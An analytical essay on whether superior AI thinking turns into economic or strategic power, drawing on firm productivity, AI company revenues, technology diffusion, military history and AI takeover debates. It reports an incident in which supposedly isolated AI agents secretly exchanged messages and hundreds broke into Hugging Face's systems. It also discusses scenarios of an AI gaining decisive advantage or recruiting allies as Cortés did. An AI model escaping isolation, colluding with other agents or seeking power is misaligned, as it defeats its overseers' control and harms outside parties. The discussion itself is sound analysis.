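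In the model, people working together could also outperform an AI that is better than any one of them. Suppose a product needs coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the firm's average scores at the two tasks, which a low score pulls down sharply. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both would beat any of these people working alone, but a firm of its copies would still have a competence of 3, because identical copies cannot cover each other's weaknesses.

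Today's AI agents do not coordinate well. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which groups of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Some of the studies are from 2025 and used older models. More recently, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10 percent of the latest AI breakthroughs to agents working together.

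A July 2026 incident is harder to interpret. During cybersecurity tests, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a coordination failure, because the agents shared false beliefs about how they would be graded and were not doing their assigned tasks. But several hundred agents did work together, so the obstacle may be getting them to work together on what their owners want.

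Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc", and its prediction of a giant firm depends on what it assumes about very large sizes. The distinction between competence and coordination still helps interpret the earlier evidence. The best-run Indian mill could not expand because its owner had no trusted relatives to run a second plant. In the model's terms, the mill lacked coordination, so better advice on weaving would have raised its output but not its size. An AI that could safely run a second plant would let the best mills take customers from the worst. But the owner would first have to trust it with purchasing, and the July incident is a reason for caution.

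### Firms built around AI

Established firms are slow to reorganise around a new technology, but new firms can organise around it from the start. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared American startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI startups had 25 percent fewer employees, their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower, and their hierarchies were about half a level shallower. Investors valued them about as highly as the others, which implies about a third more value per employee (1 / 0.75 is 1.33). However, valuations reflect what investors expect, and investors were enthusiastic about AI in those years.

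Kim and Koning think much of the difference comes from building AI into the product, so that software does work for customers that the firm would otherwise need more people to do. Giving employees AI tools seems to matter less. We can't tell from this comparison whether AI caused the difference, because founders who choose to build AI companies may prefer small teams anyway.

A study of existing startups comes closer to showing the cause. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and calculated how much of each startup's work generative AI could do. Within two quarters, employment began to fall more at startups with more of this work, although they had previously followed similar trends to the others. They also became more likely to reach the top quarter in sales.

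Gupta and colleagues' main estimate is an 8 percent fall in employment at a firm whose tasks are all exposed to AI. The average startup's exposure was 31 percent, which implies a fall of about 2.5 percent. The cuts were largest at startups whose founders had a background in coding or computer science. In the INSEAD trial, by contrast, founders gained from examples of AI use regardless of technical background, perhaps because the workshops taught them what the coders already knew.

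AI has also made it easier to start a firm. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, the number of new startups rose 6 percent, and the jobs they created largely offset those lost at existing startups. An earlier study, *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), found that founding teams in areas with high AI exposure shrank after ChatGPT, but by only 0.8 percent, from an average of two executives.

New firms can therefore get around slow incumbents, but so far only on a small scale. The startups in Gupta and colleagues' data average 11 employees and $700,000 in annual sales, so most would have to grow a great deal before a large competitor noticed them. People founded and ran all of these firms, so the results don't show how well an AI would run a business alone.

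### When AI improves AI

Unlike a good consultant, AI that does AI research can help build a better successor, which can then do more research. If this loop were strong enough, AI progress could accelerate even with no additional researchers or chips. The loop weakens if improvements become harder to find, as they have in most fields, because each round of progress then needs more research than the last.

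Tadepalli's model has two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration. AI must take over the research tasks that people still do fast enough, or those tasks will hold everything up. It must also get more done with each unit of computing power, or a fixed number of chips will have to be spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the return is

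r = growth in AI's output per unit of computing / growth in research effort

AI's efficiency at a fixed task grows by about 0.92 a year in logarithms. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at the leading AI companies, which grew by 0.86. The return to research is the ratio of these growth rates, 1.07, so doubling all the research done so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient (2^1.07). The return for taking over tasks is much higher, at 3.45.

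Both returns exceed 1, but the inputs are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in published studies and each time took the smaller of the two returns, which limits progress. This smaller return had a median of 0.99 and exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

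The most important unknown is how fast AI is becoming more efficient, which accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments. If either is a bottleneck, the loop is weaker than estimated.

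The size of the return also matters a great deal even if it is certain to exceed 1, because a return only just above 1 would mean a slow start. In Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 implies that each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 percent (2^0.07). At 2.2, the top of the likely range, the growth rate would more than double with each doubling of research.

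A different calculation suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. (This is not the Cunningham who measured gaps between plants.) They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on the companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their engineers, the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and it is rising. They describe this as a rough calculation and do not rule out that AI will reach the threshold soon.

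The two results are compatible because Tadepalli's returns describe where past trends would eventually lead, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been recently. Neither result supports Vinding's first model, in which surpassing people is enough to set off an explosion, but an explosion is consistent with both.

Faster AI research might also do little for other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could improve quickly at the narrow tasks that speed up AI research and slowly at everything else. AI companies would then report rapid progress while their models became only slightly more useful to a chair factory.

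## From better thinking to market and strategic power

A superior AI gives a firm or country power over others only after several steps, any of which can fail. The AI first has to raise its owner's productivity. The productivity lead then has to last, so rivals must not quickly copy it or buy the same thing. The owner also has to scale it up, since even a brilliant method changes little if only one small factory uses it. Finally, the owner has to turn the extra output into power, such as control of a market or an army that can win.

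Most of the evidence so far concerns productivity, and even very large productivity gains need not make a country powerful. Conversable Economist reports that, in the journal version of his essay, Charles Jones calculates that total output would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. The formula for unlimited thinking gives the same result if the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, and a doubling of output if it is 0.5. If Britain alone doubled its output, its economy would still be much smaller than China's or America's.

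### What a productivity lead buys a firm

Syverson uses a simple model to show why the most productive firm does not take over its industry. A firm's profit is

profit = R(A, L, D) − w × L − f

R is revenue, which depends on the firm's productivity A, its workforce L and industry conditions D, including the strength of its competitors. w is the wage and f is the fixed cost of staying open. Each extra worker adds less revenue than the last, either because a bigger operation is harder to run or because the firm has to cut its price to find more buyers. The firm stops hiring when another worker would bring in no more than the wage. Higher productivity raises the size at which the firm stops hiring but doesn't remove the limit.

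How much further it grows depends on how readily buyers switch between products, which σ measured in Hsieh and Klenow's work on misallocation. If every firm adds the same percentage to its costs when it sets prices, then

leader's sales / ordinary firm's sales = (productivity ratio)^(σ − 1)

If the leader has Syverson's productivity ratio of 1.92 over each of 50 ordinary rivals, its market share depends heavily on σ. If σ is 3, the leader sells 3.7 times as much as each rival and has 7 percent of the market. If σ is 10, it sells about 355 times as much and has 88 percent.

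Ready-mixed concrete hardens too quickly to travel far, so plants compete only with others nearby. In the NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2012), Syverson describes how plants in places with more construction, where customers have more plants to choose from, are more productive on average and differ less in productivity. The weakest plants cannot survive there. Even so, a busy market usually ends up with several good plants rather than one.

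Leads also fade. At the yearly rates that Syverson estimated, a plant loses half of its lead within about three years.

Some firms do come to dominate their industries. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses American census records from 1982 to 2012 for six large sectors. In manufacturing, the four largest firms' share of their industry's sales rose by an average of 1 percentage point every five years. In retail it rose by 2.3 points, or about 14 points over the whole period. The largest firms' share of sales grew faster than their share of workers.

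Autor and colleagues think concentration has risen mainly because markets increasingly favour the most productive firms. For example, buyers can compare prices more easily, and large firms can spread the cost of software over more sales. Walmart's stock-tracking systems would have been too expensive for a small chain. Weak American competition policy could be another cause, but concentration also rose in Europe, where the authorities were stricter. Industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and patents, but these correlations are small. In manufacturing, the correlation between growth in the top four firms' share and growth in TFP was about 0.06.

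The leaders gain some power over their customers. In one estimate for manufacturing, the average ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit, weighted by firm size, rose from about 1.2 to 1.8 over thirty years, while the typical firm's ratio hardly changed.

Autor and colleagues also raise the possibility that superstar firms are only modestly more productive than their rivals, and that buyers now switch so readily that a small advantage wins a large share. A 10 percent productivity lead gives a firm 21 percent more sales than an ordinary rival if σ is 3, but about six times the sales if σ is 20. Quick switching would help a seller of AI services that has a small lead, because customers can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code. However, those customers could leave just as easily when a competitor's model improved.

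Slow copying seems to help the leaders too. Concentration rose more in industries where other inventors had become slower to cite new patents, which suggests that ideas were spreading more slowly. Where the share of citations that arrived within five years was 10 percentage points lower, concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points.

Dominating one industry has not usually led to dominating others. The largest firm in a typical industry also operated in 13 other industries in 1982, but in fewer than 9 by 2012. Autor and colleagues regard companies like Amazon, which spread from one industry to the next, as exceptions.

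### AI companies as a test case

AI companies sell cognition and can use their best models before anyone else. If superior AI easily turned into market power, we should see it in their own industry.

Superior AI cognition has certainly turned into revenue. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put it at about $70 billion in late November, but that may be the older figure that Mills corrected. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* explains in a note that when a customer buys through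 a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own cut. Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than these figures suggest.

Anthropic has quickly overtaken OpenAI. You and Bye (2026) report that Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and was much larger at first, but its lead lasted less than four years.

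The leading models are also very close in quality. Parekh gives both companies the same score, 174, on the index of model capabilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the weights, are not far behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and they were still some months behind in late 2026. Benchmarks may overstate the followers' abilities, because a developer can train for a known test. The leading companies also keep stronger models in house for a while, so public scores understate their lead.

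A gap of a few months goes with a large gap in sales. Epoch AI notes that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including Mistral and the Chinese companies, had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in late 2025. Anthropic's was more than nine times as high as any of theirs. This looks like the superstar pattern, in which slightly better firms win most of the customers. But the comparison leaves out companies such as Google, which sells AI along with many other products. Anthropic and OpenAI also had more computing power, more salespeople and better-known names than the smaller developers.

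Growth on this scale is expensive. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. The full commitment is about 11 times its current annual revenue. A large part of what customers pay for better thinking therefore goes to companies that make chips and run data centres, as the weak-link model would predict.

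So far, a lead in AI has brought in money, but companies have spent heavily to scale it up, and it spreads to rivals within months. No AI company can dictate terms to everyone else, since an unhappy Anthropic customer can switch to OpenAI. This evidence is limited, though, because these companies mostly sell their AI. A company that kept its best model to itself and used it to trade shares or design drugs might do better or worse, and nobody has tried that on a large scale with a model far ahead of its rivals'.

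### Inventing a technology and spreading it

For countries, being first to invent has often mattered less than one might expect. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares three industrial revolutions and argues that the countries that rose were the ones that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries. This differs from a common view that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industry and collecting the profits.

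Britain dominated cotton, the most spectacular industry of the first industrial revolution, but Ding attributes Britain's rise mainly to the spread of iron machinery through many trades. That spread depended more on having many mechanics who could build and repair the machines than on outstanding scientists, whom France also had.

Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the age, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Americans applied machine tools to sewing machines, bicycles, farm equipment and much else, and their colleges trained large numbers of engineers to a common standard. A century later, Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and memory chips, so many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers in more parts of the economy, and Japan never caught up in productivity.

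Three episodes are too few to prove Ding's argument. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of cheap land and coal, and it is easier to pick out the technology that mattered once we know which country won. But the argument fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that incomes diverged in the twentieth century because countries differed in how intensively they used technology, not in when they first adopted it.

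If Ding is right, a country whose models are six months behind could gain more from AI than the leader, provided that its hospitals, factories and offices use AI more. The relevant skills would be those of ordinary engineers and managers who can fit AI into existing work. However, the advantage he describes built up over decades, so it is a poor guide to cases where a country gains a great deal within a year or two, or where a single discovery has immediate military value.

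### Armies and new weapons

Military history gives similar reason for caution. Stephen Biddle found in *Military Power* (2004) that economic output, population and number of troops predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. He puts much more weight on how armies use what they have. Since 1918, modern firepower has destroyed any force that stays in the open, so soldiers have had to disperse, hide, move in small groups and combine infantry, tanks and artillery. Many armies understand these methods but cannot carry them out, because that takes long training and officers who trust their juniors to make decisions.

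In the 1991 Gulf War, American cavalry destroyed a larger Iraqi force at the Battle of 73 Easting with hardly any losses. The Americans had thermal sights that worked through a sandstorm, and the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly and lacked proper lookouts. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports computer simulations of the battle in which American losses rose sharply when the Iraqi mistakes were corrected and the American technology stayed the same. This suggests that better technology makes an opponent's mistakes much more damaging but helps much less against an opponent who makes few.

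A superior AI might be good at finding an opponent's errors, because this is cognitive work. It might also supply some of the skill that badly trained armies lack, for instance by planning attacks or steering drones. Biddle argued in 2023 that new weapons had not transformed the war in Ukraine, and that tank losses were comparable to those of the world wars. Cheap drones have since become far more important, so his judgement now looks too confident. Even so, both sides copied each other's drones and countermeasures within months, and neither won quickly.

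Michael Horowitz finds in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the two main obstacles to armed forces adopting an innovation are its cost and the reorganisation it requires. Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, but its navy long treated aircraft mainly as scouts for battleships. The American and Japanese navies reorganised around carriers and used them better. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz compares AI to the combustion engine, which improved many weapons but was not itself a weapon. He expects that the first country to use military AI will keep its lead longer if the technology comes from secret military research than if it comes from commercial companies, as it mostly does at present, because rivals can buy or imitate commercial products.

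### Whether one project could pull away from everyone

The people and organisations in these cases all improve slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI could improve so fast that the first project to build one smarter than people would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

He compares how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far behind the nearest competitor is. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union did. If the jump in AI took a few weeks, a rival four months behind would arrive too late. If it took ten years, several projects would make the jump more or less together.

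The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom replies that human governments hold back for reasons an AI might not share. They dislike risk, have moral scruples, struggle to act as one, and cannot be sure that an attack would succeed. That is fair, but the Americans also had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, so their monopoly gave them less military power than it might suggest.

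A faster pace of invention would make a short lead more valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If progress were ten times as fast, a five-month lead would be worth about as much as a 49-month lead at the usual pace. But they expect a smaller speed-up where research needs slow experiments, so a country could be decades ahead in designs and only slightly ahead in equipment.

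In 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length whether a single project could get that far ahead. Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought that intelligence rests on a fairly small number of deep insights. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and evolution had little time to redesign them, yet humans can do far more, including travel to the Moon. A small team with the right insights might therefore build an AI that improves itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. Such an AI could overtake the rest of the world before anyone else understood its discoveries.

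Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of a vast amount of detailed knowledge, which many organisations build up and trade. He pointed to the beginnings of farming and industry, the biggest past accelerations of growth. Much of the rest of the world gained along with the pioneers, through trade and copying, and more so with industry than with farming. He thought an AI project that tried to make everything itself would lose to projects that bought and sold improvements, just as a city that refused to trade would fall behind.

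Each was right about something. Yudkowsky was right that general learning methods would beat systems that people had filled with facts by hand, which were still serious rivals in 2008. But the learning methods needed enormous amounts of data and computing power. That favored large companies with rich suppliers over small teams, and several such companies have stayed within months of each other. Self-improvement is the part of Yudkowsky's case that events have not tested. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that it does not yet sustain itself.

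A country might pull away from the others even if no single project does. Tom Davidson examines this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). As with adoption lags, a short lead in time is worth little while growth is slow and steady, but it becomes more and more valuable if growth keeps accelerating.

Suppose that output is proportional to 1/x, where x is the number of years left before it would become infinite. Then for a country with a six-month lead,

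leader's output / follower's output = (x + 0.5) / x

The ratio is 1.05 when the leader has ten years left, 2 when it has six months left, and 6 when it has about five weeks left. The ratio rises even though the leader has done nothing to the follower, which is growing along the same path.

Output cannot become infinite, so growth must eventually slow, and then the follower starts to close the gap. The outcome depends on whether the leader has by then secured an advantage the follower can't undo, such as control of most of the world's factories or raw materials, or a weapon with no defence against it.

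Trade can reduce the leader's advantage as well as increase it. Superior AI is worth most in combination with workers and machines, and most of those are in other countries, so a company that owns it would earn more by selling it abroad than by keeping it at home. Foreign governments could tax the resulting factories. Some suppliers are also in a strong position to bargain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and it could refuse a poor deal from the leader and wait six months for a rival's AI to become good enough. Davidson thinks a whole country would be unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world unless its government restricted what its companies sold.

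Rivals can erode a leader's advantage by copying its products, and their speed depends on the AI they have. Engineers without comparable AI would need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, by which time the leader might have replaced it twice, but an AI only slightly worse than the leader's could make them much faster. The leading models are now for sale almost everywhere, which makes it less likely that one country will pull far ahead of the rest. That could change quickly if the leading companies stopped selling their best models, or if their government stopped them.

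### Mexico and Peru

People who think that a small group with a modest advantage could take over often cite the Spanish conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital had fallen by August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that their technology was only somewhat better than their opponents', and that the rest of their advantage came from experience, cunning and good information about the other side. He adds the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean a few years earlier without the help of European diseases.

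Historians have disputed much of the traditional story. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that tens of thousands of local allies, chiefly from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been fighting for decades, fought alongside Cortés. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the final siege. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans of this period had no general military superiority over the large Asian and African states, and usually got their footholds by deferring to local rulers.

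The story also leaves out failed expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, led an expedition to Florida in 1528 with the same kinds of weapons and horses as Cortés. About 300 men marched inland, and four of them eventually reached Mexico.

These objections make it less likely that a small advantage leads to conquest, but they do not rule it out. Cortés had only 500 men, but he allied with people who wanted the Aztec empire defeated and ended up leading the coalition. An AI, or a group that controlled one, could likewise look for allies in existing conflicts. The Spanish case suggests that political skill can substitute for a good deal of scale when the other side is already divided.

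### Why harm can arrive before benefits

Weak links limit the economic gains from better thinking but not the damage it can do. Charles Jones notes that "damaging one link in the chain can be very costly". An economy gets the full benefit of AI only when AI has improved nearly every step, whereas an attacker needs to disable only one. His example is an AI, superhuman at writing software, that someone could misuse to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

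The production function from the weak-link model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that software earns 2 percent of income, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and T is the amount of working software compared with today. Output compared with today is then

new Y = 1 / (0.02 / T + 0.98)

Unlimited software would raise output by only the 2 percent already calculated. Output would fall by 15 percent if nine-tenths of today's software stopped working, and by two-thirds if 99 percent did. The formula assumes that nobody has a backup or goes back to paper, so it overstates the loss from a short interruption. But losing most of an input that is cheap, hard to replace and used everywhere would lower output much more than an unlimited supply would raise it.

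The number of people who could do the damage also matters. In his slides, Jones says that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them, and he worries about an AI that would help anyone design a dangerous virus. He thinks it would be easy to justify spending a third of one percent of American output, about $100 billion a year, on AI safety.

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others gave a similar warning in an open letter, telling organisations that they had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. Some signatories sell security products, but they also see what their own models can do.

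Sabotage gives limited power. Someone who can shut down a country's water supply may be able to extort money or deter an attack, but cannot run the country that way. The target can also retaliate. Sabotage could be more useful to a leader in AI who used it to keep rivals from catching up.

The clearest recent case of thinking alone producing something of strategic value is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the algorithms that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone found them. The companies reported them to the American government and are not publishing their methods. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to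 the public, and the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers are not affected.

The discovery needed no new factory, army or customers, and physical experiments did not slow it down. But to read a rival's messages, a government would have to intercept them and have enough computing power to exploit the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed how much computing power that would take. The weakness would also be valuable only while it stayed secret, because a target that learned of it would change its systems.

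That secrecy looks fragile. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If only one company had made the discovery and told nobody, it or its government might have held a real advantage for a while. Even rumours had an effect, with a week of conflicting warnings rattling markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

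Organisations can already defend themselves by switching to the newer cryptographic standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Both have money and expertise, and understand the danger. A hospital or a small bank first has to find out where its systems use the old cryptography, often in equipment that another company made, and then pay to replace it. Slow diffusion will delay these repairs, just as it delays the benefits of AI.
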